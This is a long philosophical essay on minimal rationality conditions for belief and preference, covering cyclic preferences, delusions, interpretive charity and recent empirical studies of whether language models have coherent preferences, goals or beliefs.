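In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper tries to show that cyclical preferences involve a contradiction. Piper holds that an agent with genuine preferences must apply the concepts of higher and lower rank consistently over a series of comparisons, and must remember how the two options she is comparing relate to the third. If she ranks *F* above *G* and *G* above *H*, she has placed *F* above *H*. If she then ranks *H* above *F*, she is thinking of *F* as both above *H* and not above it, which breaks Piper's rule of horizontal consistency.

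This works for rankings, because "higher in the ranking than" is transitive by definition. But an agent might choose between options in pairs without ranking them, and pairwise comparisons can form a cycle without contradiction, as in rock-paper-scissors. Tom might like A better than B for its colour, B better than C for its subject, and C better than A for its frame. Piper could reply that Tom then has no genuine preferences among the prints. That may be a sensible use of "genuine", but it makes transitivity part of the definition of a genuine preference and leaves open whether Tom has goals.

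People's choices are sometimes circular. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment with five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Each step raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Some people took the bigger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked nearly the same, but took the safer bet when choosing between the first and the last, because the difference in chances was obvious.

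Such cycles seem to be limited. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which found that violations of transitivity occur mostly between options that a person values about equally, and that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random error in people's choices.

Tversky's subjects are a good counterexample to Davidson if he meant that no agent could have cyclic preferences. We understand their cycle because we can see the rule of thumb that produced it, and because they otherwise behave like people who want money. But if all of an agent's preferences belonged to cycles, and we could find no such explanation, we would struggle to say that the agent wanted anything. So, as with contradictory beliefs, an agent must avoid or remove some of its cycles, but not all of them.

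### A logic for attitudes of every kind

Cycles resemble contradictions, but failing to intend the means to one's ends is a different kind of fault, closer to failing to draw a conclusion. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden give a general account that covers both. They call the whole set of an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions, preferences and other attitudes its constitution. A theory of rationality says which constitutions are rational. Given any such theory, they define three properties:

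- A constitution is consistent if it is rational or could become rational by the addition of attitudes.
- It is complete if it is rational or could become rational by the removal of attitudes.
- It is closed if it already contains every attitude that it rationally entails, meaning every attitude found in all the rational constitutions that include it.

Suppose the robot intends to bring the cup and believes that it must open the cupboard, but does not intend to open it. Its constitution is consistent, because adding the missing intention would make it rational, but it is not closed. If the robot prefers the cup to the bowl and also the bowl to the cup, its constitution is inconsistent, because no addition would make it rational. It may still be complete, since removing one of the preferences could make it rational.

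Familiar rules fall into the same three groups. The rule against preference cycles is a consistency rule because it forbids holding certain attitudes together. The rule that you must prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them is a completeness rule. Transitivity is a closedness rule, like the rule that someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, must also believe *q*. Dietrich and colleagues prove that a constitution is consistent exactly when it satisfies every consistency rule that follows from the theory, and likewise for completeness and closedness.

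A theory of rationality can imply unstated rules that link attitudes of different kinds. Suppose a theory requires you to intend whatever you believe you ought to do, and forbids intending both to go and not to go. Then believing that you ought to go while intending not to go is inconsistent, because no rational constitution contains both.

This is a neat way to extend logic to goals, but it leaves open which theory of rationality to adopt, a question Dietrich and colleagues deliberately set aside. Full closedness is also too demanding for any real agent, for the same reason that deductive closure is. And on many theories, something with no attitudes at all, such as a stone, passes every test. It has nothing to be inconsistent about and no premises to draw conclusions from, and Dietrich and colleagues allow theories that require no particular beliefs or preferences. Such conditions can count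 against an interpretation of an agent, but they can't show that there is an agent to interpret.

### When are two outcomes the same?

John Broome raised a more basic problem for the ban on cycles. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when he could be climbing.

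This looks like a cycle, but Maurice can deny that it is one. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely restful, he may say, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. So they are different outcomes. He has four options rather than three, and he ranks them in a perfectly good order:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down the mountains

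Maurice's defence seems fair, but anyone can use it. Tom can say that owning print C when he could have had A is a different outcome from owning C when he could have had B. If every difference counts, no option ever appears in two different choices, so no pattern of choices can be cyclic. Transitivity therefore rules out no behaviour unless someone specifies which differences matter.

Broome's answer is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice presumably gives Maurice a reason to distinguish his two ways of staying at home. Tom would have to explain why it matters which other print was on the table. This makes transitivity a real constraint again, but what seemed a formal condition now depends on a substantive one about what an agent can reasonably care about.

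Alternatively, outcomes could count as different whenever the agent cares about the difference. This is less demanding, but an interpreter cannot start from it while she is still trying to find out what the agent cares about. She can look for evidence in the agent's other behaviour. If Maurice minds about cowardice, he should also be reluctant to keep quiet when a colleague is bullying someone. If Tom's distinction makes no difference to anything else he does, the interpreter has as little reason to believe in it as in the desires we might invent for Dennett's lectern. Even this test relies on her judgement that holidays and bullying raise the same concern.

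### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers have recently tested these conditions on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, and each model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

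A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they represented the utility of each outcome *x* by a bell curve with average μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

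The curves fitted the answers of larger models better, and those answers contained fewer cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also tested for something like means-end reasoning, using 20 small scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. The larger the model, the more it valued starting points according to where they led. This pattern broke down when the scenarios had unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

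These results are impressive as evidence about a model's answers but weaker as evidence about its goals, because a model that says it would prefer a kayak does nothing to get one. The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking hardly changed when they translated the questions or altered their wording and labels. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, got different results when they allowed the model to decline to choose. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

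Khan and colleagues also asked five models survey questions about values. Listing the possible answers in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of a phrase, often changed the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

GPT-4o's two sets of answers about countries differ, though each might be complete and free of cycles, since indifference is allowed. A person might likewise sincerely say that all lives matter equally and then favour one group when forced to choose. An interpreter could treat the forced choices as revealing a hidden bias or as breaking a tie, and the ban on cycles does not rule out either reading.

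### Harder tests of coherence

A ranking of a fixed list might also fail to extend to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, forming seven-step ladders from least to most desirable. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times. If a model prefers *A* to *B* and an improved *A* to *A*, it should not prefer *B* to the improved *A*, because that would complete a cycle. So with each step up a ladder, a model should choose the ladder's outcome over an unrelated one at least as often as before.

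The study covered 16 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they ordered them correctly 97.3 per cent of the time. But on average only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences rose without a dip, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a good deal, raising the smallest from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. Size did not help consistently, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest.

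The test is strict. Each sequence has six steps, so a model that erred independently at only about 8 per cent of them would keep roughly 60 per cent of its sequences free of dips. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. However, failures were much more common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom than for outcomes about the survival of life and species, whereas simple noise would have spread them evenly. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

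*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) develops a related explanation, that a model may draw on several rankings, each of them coherent. Suppose that it follows each of three rankings a third of the time: *A*, *B*, *C*; then *B*, *C*, *A*; then *C*, *A*, *B*. It will prefer *A* to *B* two times in three, *B* to *C* two times in three, and *C* to *A* two times in three. Its majority preferences therefore form a cycle, though none of the rankings does. This explanation preserves coherence by giving the agent several rankings, whereas Maurice did so by distinguishing outcomes more finely. It carries the same risk, because with enough rankings one could explain any pattern of answers.

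Ford and colleagues tested whether models' answers about money are consistent. They described a customer's tastes to six models and asked how much the customer would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and the flights cost $200 and $180. The first flight is then $100 below the customer's limit and the second is $70 below, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. When asked directly how much cheaper an option would have to be, the models often gave answers that conflicted with their earlier ones, and no single set of values fitted all their answers. Because the preferences were the customer's, this result is a reason not to trust models to report someone else's goals, but it does not bear on whether models have goals of their own.

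### From answers to actions

Choices are better evidence of goals when the model has to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and had to answer one from each pair. More capable models had fewer cycles (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A), with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle frequency. Some models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without those models the correlation was −0.60, and in a similar experiment with workplace tasks it was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

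In another experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They were generally more likely to pick the shorter version if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. This looks more like pursuing a goal, because choosing the shorter list actually spares the model some sorting. But the experiment offered only one way to avoid the work. An interpreter would have better evidence if the model also found other ways, as Romeo finds another way to reach Juliet when a wall separates them.

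Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first repeated the earlier procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for checking. Then they asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Other language models judged 8,400 pairs of the results without knowing which version each came from.

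The work the models did for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort, the models' work won 76.8 per cent of the time, which shows that the models could do better.

On Stalnaker's definition of desire, a model that wanted the outcome and believed a better essay would help bring it about would tend to write a better essay. So the models either did not want the outcomes or did not believe the story about the sponsor. A further test counts somewhat against the second explanation. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' work got worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The models had evidently taken some notice of the promise, though training to avoid harmful requests might produce the same effect. A conscientious human translator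 might also work equally hard for a charity she loved and one she disliked. The experiment therefore does not show that the models have no goals, but it does show that a coherent ranking is poor evidence of a goal.

Games give a similar result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares models' answers to questions about preferences with their moves in games where the outcome also depends on other players. The models had to play characters with different priorities, based on 24 descriptions. The paper reports that the preferences inferred from the answers did not consistently explain the moves, although the characters' broad priorities did show in how the models played.

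### Mistakes with and without a pattern

An agent's mistakes may also reveal its goals. If it is pursuing the wrong goal, we might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time, and if it has no stable goal, to go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

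error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around their average. The measure of incoherence is the proportion of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If all 30 of a model's programs fail, its error is 1, all from bias. If 15 of them pass, its error is 0.5, half from bias and half from variance, so its incoherence is 50 per cent.

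Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance between attempts. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error for larger Qwen3 models than for smaller ones, but on the hardest questions the share was about the same or larger. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

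Incoherence, the share of a model's error that is due to variance, can rise as the model improves. A model that passes the test 27 times out of 30 has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 90 per cent. Better performance does not explain the effect of longer reasoning on incoherence, since the models scored about the same on their longer and shorter attempts.

More seriously, the experimenters chose the correct results, so bias measures distance from their goal, not from any goal the model may have. A programmer who secretly wanted to delay a project might break a different part of it every day, and her errors would look incoherent although her goal never changed. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a large bias, but nobody would say it was trying to get the answer wrong.

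## Does an agent that fails a condition have no beliefs?

A woman insists that an impostor has replaced her husband, yet she goes on living with the man and never looks for the real one. An interpreter could suppose that she only imagines this and doesn't believe it. He could attribute something else to her that explains her behaviour, such as a fear of what the impostor would do if she left. Or he could accept that she has the belief and conclude that she is irrational.

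All three responses have drawbacks. An interpreter who denies the belief needs another explanation for what it seemed to explain, such as why she locks her bedroom door at night. If he always reinterprets, he will never find out that anyone has made a mistake. If he ascribes irrational beliefs too freely, he can no longer predict what people will do. How freely he may ascribe them depends on how much rationality belief requires. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence about how rational people are.

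### What people get wrong

The four-card task that Ludwig discusses is known in psychology as the selection task. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports results from a version by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird in which one half of each card was masked. The visible halves showed a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right, and no circle on the right. Subjects had to say which hidden halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The correct choice is the first and last cards, since only those two could break the rule. Five of 128 university students got it right. The most common mistakes were to choose the first card alone, or the two cards with visible circles.

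When subjects removed the masks from the first and last cards, they found a circle under each, so the last card broke the rule. Many agreed that it did but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first. But the task is much easier with familiar material. In one experiment, 22 of 24 subjects correctly chose which envelopes to turn over to check that every sealed one had a fivepenny stamp.

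Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people also misjudge the probability of combinations. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels describe the pair's best-known example in *Delusions and Madmen*. Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most subjects thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This judgment must be wrong, because if five in every hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers.

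In a related study, one group of subjects estimated the probability that a person was a lawyer, and another group estimated the probability that the same person was a Republican lawyer. If the person sounded like a Republican but not like a lawyer, "Republican lawyer" got the higher estimate. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people average how well someone fits each stereotype. A man who scores 1 out of 10 as a lawyer and 9 out of 10 as a Republican would then score 5 as a Republican lawyer. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody in that study necessarily held inconsistent beliefs, but the people who ranked the statements about Linda did.

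### Are these people irrational believers?

Stich uses the selection task against Dennett, who had argued that an irrational person's beliefs can't be described in any stable way because we presuppose full rationality when we ascribe beliefs. Stich answers that the subjects' beliefs are easy to describe. The subjects understood the problem and what the experimenters were asking. They mistakenly believed that they needed to see certain cards, and some defended this belief vigorously.

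This is a good argument against requiring perfect rationality, but not against a minimal condition. Both of the common wrong answers include the first card, so most subjects made one of the two inferences they needed. Stich's confidence that they understood the problem also depends on finding them largely rational, as Ludwig says of such experiments. Smithies and colleagues point out that even the psychologists most pessimistic about human reasoning think our rules of thumb often give sensible answers.

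The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that the errors are like slips of the tongue, and that normal people must know how to reason correctly. His reason was that our standards of good reasoning rest on people's intuitions about particular inferences, much as a grammar rests on speakers' intuitions about sentences. Stich replies that people's intuitions about reasoning differ, so Cohen needs some way to choose between them. Cohen cannot simply side with the majority, because most people seem to have poor intuitions about statistics.

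Evolution does not guarantee that believers are rational either, because natural selection can favour a way of forming beliefs that usually leads to false ones if it helps an animal survive. Stich describes experiments by John Garcia and others in which rats ate food with a distinctive flavour and then became ill from radiation. After a single episode, they avoided that flavour, and other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. A rat that treats its last unusual meal as the cause of every illness may be wrong most of the time, but it is less likely to die of poisoning.

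Stich proposes that when we ascribe beliefs to something, we presuppose that it is similar to us rather than that it is rational. We can easily describe mistakes that we can imagine making ourselves, and a blatant contradiction puzzles us because we cannot imagine believing it. This fits the experiments well. But a being that never made the mistake about Linda would be less like us and no harder to interpret. Stich could reply that it is still similar in the relevant ways, since we can imagine reasoning correctly too. Those similarities then seem to include drawing some sensible conclusions from one's beliefs, which is close to Cherniak's minimal condition.

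### Should interpreters have a fixed rule?

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, ask what rule of charity social scientists should follow. They distinguish five, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour that interpretation in advance.
3. Do not judge people irrational unless you have evidence about what they are doing instead of following the norm.
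4. Judge them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge them irrational.

They adopt rule 3, reject rules 4 and 5, and consider rules 1 and 2 too weak to help much. Their main argument is that research should determine how well people reason, and a strict rule would settle the question in advance. If a gambler bets badly, for example, a charitable economist can always say that the gambler was betting for amusement. A strict rule would also leave teachers with nothing to correct, yet students reason better about statistics after training.

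One of their examples shows how rule 3 works. Subjects thought that a small hospital, with 15 births a day, was no more likely than a large one, with 45, to have a day with an unusual proportion of boys. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days at the small hospital and 7 per cent at the large one. A psychologist can judge the subjects mistaken because she can describe their reasoning, which leaves out the principle that small samples vary more than large ones.

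Thagard and Nisbett extend this to open contradictions. The Nuer of East Africa reportedly affirm that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light, which would be inconsistent if "is" meant "is identical to". This example is weak because the asymmetry is itself a reason to read "is" differently, as in "ice is water", which doesn't imply that water is always ice. Their better example is the German philosopher Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both "here and not here" at the same moment. The context makes clear that he meant to challenge the principle of contradiction, so translating him as saying something consistent would misrepresent him.

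Hegel's case therefore counts against a rule that interpreters must never find a contradiction. But a translator can be sure that he contradicts himself only because he uses the German words for "and" and "not" in the ordinary way nearly everywhere else. Thagard and Nisbett similarly say that we should trust a well-established translation of a foreign language when it yields an occasional contradiction. This gives an interpreter a reason to tolerate occasional contradictions, but only from a speaker who is otherwise consistent enough for her to establish a translation.

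### Errors that make sense

Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in 1973. According to this principle, an interpreter should try to make an agent intelligible rather than right, by assuming that the agent's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world much as the interpreter's own are.

Suppose a guest looks at a wax apple on the table and says, "That apple looks ripe." A real, ripe apple is hidden from him behind the fruit bowl. An interpreter who only wanted to make him right might take him to be talking about the hidden apple. Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter should instead ascribe to him a false belief about the wax apple, because anyone standing where he is would make the same mistake.

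The principle also allows inconsistency. O'Brien describes interpretation as an exercise in empathy, in which we have to grasp how someone else sees the world but need not agree with them. We can therefore understand his gullible citizens despite their contradictions.

The principle of humanity still contains a minimal rationality condition, though a weaker one than Davidson's. It does not require most of a person's beliefs to be true, and O'Brien's version does not require most of them to be consistent either. But making sense of an error means seeing how the person could have arrived at it from what she saw, believed or wanted. If her supposed beliefs had no such connections, an interpreter would have nothing to empathise with.

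Its weakness is that it makes the interpreter the standard. Stich mentions a toad that learns in one trial to avoid a noxious millipede but keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. Few of us can imagine doing that, but we can still explain it, because the toad apparently takes small moving things to be food unless they have tasted bad. Whether or not a toad has beliefs, the example suggests that an interpreter who cannot empathise with a creature may be able to rely on evidence about how it works, as Thagard and Nisbett's third rule requires.

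### Delusions

Psychiatrists call the conviction that an impostor has replaced a spouse or relative Capgras delusion. In Cotard delusion, a patient says that she is dead. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence. Smithies and colleagues set out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

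- Delusions are beliefs.
- If delusions are beliefs, they do not meet even minimal standards of rationality.
- All beliefs meet minimal standards of rationality.

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft deny that delusions are beliefs. They think that the patient is imagining something and mistakes her imagining for believing. This would explain why a woman with Capgras delusion, who says that an impostor has replaced her husband, might not search for him, since people don't usually search for someone they only imagine to be missing. The view fits less well with patients who become aggressive towards the supposed impostor, or who reason from their delusions. One Cotard patient, whose delusion was that he was dead, concluded from the heat during a visit to South Africa that he must be in hell.

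The psychologist Brendan Maher thought that delusions are beliefs, but argued that they are reasonable responses to strange experiences. A Capgras patient may recognise her husband's face without the usual warm feeling, and infer that he must be someone else. Smithies and colleagues object that a brain injury would be a far more likely explanation for the missing feeling, and that patients often keep their delusions when they hear strong evidence against them. Some people with damage to one part of the frontal lobe also lack the usual feelings towards familiar faces, yet they do not think their relatives are impostors. So something must have gone wrong with the Capgras patient's reasoning as well as her experience.

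Lisa Bortolotti accepts that delusions are irrational beliefs and rejects the requirement that beliefs be rational. She points out that we use delusions to explain and predict what patients do, just as we use other beliefs. She also argues that delusions differ only in degree from superstition, racial prejudice and self-deception. An experiment that Stich describes supports this second argument, because it shows that ordinary people can also hold on to a belief after losing their evidence for it. Subjects tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received false reports of how well they had done. The experimenters then explained that the reports were false and showed the subjects the instructions for producing them. Subjects who had received good reports still rated their own ability much higher than the others did.

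Smithies and colleagues use Bortolotti's comparison to argue against her. If delusions resemble ordinary irrational beliefs, and ordinary irrational beliefs meet a minimal standard, then delusions probably meet it too. Her own account of belief requires some sensitivity to evidence, some connection with other attitudes and some effect on behaviour. Only some effects count, because a belief that caused nothing but random twitches would not explain anything. Bortolotti has therefore weakened the rationality condition but not removed it.

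This seems right for the man who inferred that he was in hell. Currie and Ravenscroft's account would be more plausible for a patient whose delusion affected only what she said, so there may be no single answer for all delusions.

Smithies and colleagues reject even a minimal condition, on other grounds. They start with real delusions and imagine increasingly extreme cases, ending with a community of aliens who feel convinced of their beliefs even though those beliefs have none of the usual rational connections. They say any line between the real and imaginary cases would be arbitrary. On their view, how a state feels from the inside is part of what makes it a belief.

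Jago's colour patches, which run gradually from red to orange, illustrate that the two ends of a gradual series need not be alike. It is also unclear why an alien's feeling of conviction should be about rain rather than cups if the feeling never affects what the alien infers, expects or does. A defender could say that the alien's concepts get their content in some other way, perhaps from what causes them. Such minds are therefore hard to rule out, but an interpreter would have no way to find out what they believed.

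### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

Delusional patients plainly have many other beliefs. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, apply a rationality condition to a system that may have none. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

If both premises are true, ChatGPT does not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) report in *How LLMs Might Think* that Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support its conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang claim only that the first premise is true by and large, so it allows for the mistakes that psychologists have found. To defend it, they ask us to consider something "who in no case at all responds correctly to its evidence". They say we would do better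 to conclude that it is not a thinker than that it is a wildly irrational one.

The second premise rests on how language models work. A model learns which tokens (words or parts of words) tend to follow others. Stoljar and Zhang argue that if it had beliefs to reason from, they would be about these patterns, such as that "Paris" usually comes after "The capital of France is". The belief that Paris *is* the capital of France would not follow from such beliefs, because it is about a city, not a word. They accept that the model's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

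Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise, arguing that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a student's reasoning as wrong does not conclude that the student wasn't reasoning. If ChatGPT is irrational because it makes incorrect inferences, then it thinks.

This reply is too quick, because the teacher's student gets other things right, and so the example does not show that someone could get every inference wrong. Stoljar and Zhang can agree that anything that makes bad inferences is thinking, and add that nothing makes only bad inferences. A machine that always moved from one sentence to another regardless of whether the first supported the second would probably not be inferring at all, and it would have no beliefs by Cherniak's standards.

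### How much rationality does the argument need?

The case that Stoljar and Zhang describe does not fully support their first premise. If something that *never* responds correctly to evidence cannot be a thinker, then a thinker must sometimes respond correctly, but it does not follow that most of its inferences must be correct. A minimal version of the premise, that a thinker makes some of the sound and useful inferences available to it, is easier to defend, because people who do badly at many kinds of reasoning clearly think.

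With this weaker premise, the argument needs the stronger claim that ChatGPT makes hardly any correct inferences, if it makes inferences at all. A list of its mistakes could not establish that, any more than Wason's results show that students cannot think. But Stoljar and Zhang's point about words, if sound, would establish it, because the point applies to every conclusion the model reaches about the world. So the minimal premise could support their argument. Whether it does depends on whether a language model could reason only from beliefs about words.

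There are good reasons to doubt this. A system's calculations need not be its beliefs. Your visual system does complicated calculations to work out how far away a cup is, but you do not infer the distance from them. Gottlieb and colleagues draw the same distinction between what a language model does and what its parts do. Facts about words can also be evidence about the world. If thousands of atlases and encyclopedias contain the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", that is an excellent reason to think it true, at least for anyone with grounds to trust such books.

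Stoljar and Zhang also seem to have chosen the least favourable interpretation. If we take the model's premises and conclusions to be all about cities, or all about words, many of its inferences are sound. It looks irrational only if we take its premises to be about words and its conclusions to be about cities, and an interpreter needs some independent reason to mix the two. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations of the world on several philosophical theories, though this leaves open whether those representations are beliefs.

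### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that a model might be neither rational nor irrational. Someone who has been sick after eating a certain fish may feel ill whenever she smells it, even if she knows the fish was not to blame. The link between the smell and the nausea is an association, and it weakens only if she often smells the fish without becoming ill, or comes to connect the smell with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association.

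Their evidence is how people change models' behavior. Further training on ordinary text can stop a model from writing "furiously" after "sleep", much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food. When human raters give rude answers low scores, the model learns to avoid them, similar to how a dog learns from a shock to stay in the yard. In both cases, training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds.

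Conversation is the difficult case. If a user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9, apparently by finding a rule. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like association, but they argue that the model still isn't responding to reasons. In their view, responding to a reason requires believing it, and a new belief would require a change in the weights, which stay fixed during a conversation.

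That argument assumes that only the weights can hold beliefs. People have both short-term and long-term memory, and Cherniak's strictest demands apply to what a person is actively thinking about. A man who could no longer form lasting memories might still learn that his train was late, decide to have a coffee, and forget both within minutes. Most of us would say he believed for a while that the train was late. A model's working record of a conversation might play a role similar to his short-term memory.

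If Gottlieb and colleagues were right, the model might think in a loose sense but have no beliefs. A person can associate "lawyer" with "unscrupulous" without believing that lawyers are unscrupulous. A creature whose thoughts were linked only by association would not draw conclusions, so it would fail the minimal inference condition.

### Does the second premise fit current systems?

Stoljar and Zhang wrote about the ChatGPT of 2024 or earlier. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the psychologist Michal Kosinski says early models could only "intuit the next word in a sentence" and had no way to slow down and examine their assumptions. He and his colleagues found that later versions could solve problems more carefully. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. When they work as agents, they can also run a program, read the error message,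 change the program and run it again.

Better performance does not by itself answer the objection about words, since Stoljar and Zhang could say that an error message is only more text. But that reply is harder to defend when the text reports what just happened and the model acts on it. If an agent finds that a file is missing, looks for it in another folder and then uses it, the simplest belief-based explanation is that the agent believed the file was missing and then learned where it was. An interpreter who attributed only beliefs about the words "file" and "missing" would have to explain why the agent looked in the other folder.

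In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan thinks that the word "belief" belongs in situations where someone finds something out and adjusts what they say and do. A simple chatbot cannot, for example, go and see whether a pot is full of water. He adds that there is less need for caution about using the word as engineers give such systems more abilities. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and treats our everyday habit of ascribing beliefs to language models as a reason to think that they have them, though contrary evidence could outweigh it.

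If a household robot that runs on a language model looks into the pot, finds it empty and fills it before turning on the stove, it is hard to argue that the robot never responds correctly to its evidence. Current systems still make mistakes that no sensible person would make, though, and someone could deny that they think on the grounds that they aren't conscious, or for another reason unrelated to rationality.

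## Do the conditions settle what an agent believes and wants?

Even when an agent meets every minimal condition, an interpreter may still have several incompatible accounts of what it thinks. Requiring the agent's beliefs to be mostly true rules out some of these accounts, such as one that swaps "red" and "blue" throughout. Other swaps are harder to rule out because they don't change whether any belief is true.

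### Swapping the objects

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that one can reinterpret a language so that its words refer to different things but every sentence keeps its truth value. In his best-known example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees, yet "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

Suppose that a kitchen contains only a red cup, a cracked bowl and a plain spoon, and that a robot has a term for each object and each property. We can shift every term along by one place:

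| The robot's term | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the cup" | the cup | the bowl |
| "the bowl" | the bowl | the spoon |
| "the spoon" | the spoon | the cup |
| "red" | applies to the cup | applies to the bowl, because the cup is red |
| "cracked" | applies to the bowl | applies to the spoon, because the bowl is cracked |

On the shifted interpretation, "the cup is red" ascribes to the bowl a property that the bowl has only if the cup is red. The sentence is therefore true on both interpretations, and painting the cup blue would make it false on both. "The spoon is cracked" is false on both.

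The method works for any permutation π, a rule that pairs each object with exactly one object, possibly itself, and never pairs two objects with the same one. If a name referred to *a*, it now refers to π(*a*), and if a predicate applied to *x*, it now applies to π(*x*). Then "*a* is *F*" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. Relations such as "is on" work the same way. Three objects have six permutations, and ten have more than three million.

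No formal condition rules these interpretations out. The robot's consistent beliefs stay consistent, each one still ascribes a property to an object, and its concepts support the same inferences. Requiring the beliefs to be true does not rule the interpretations out either, because the shifted beliefs are as true as the originals.

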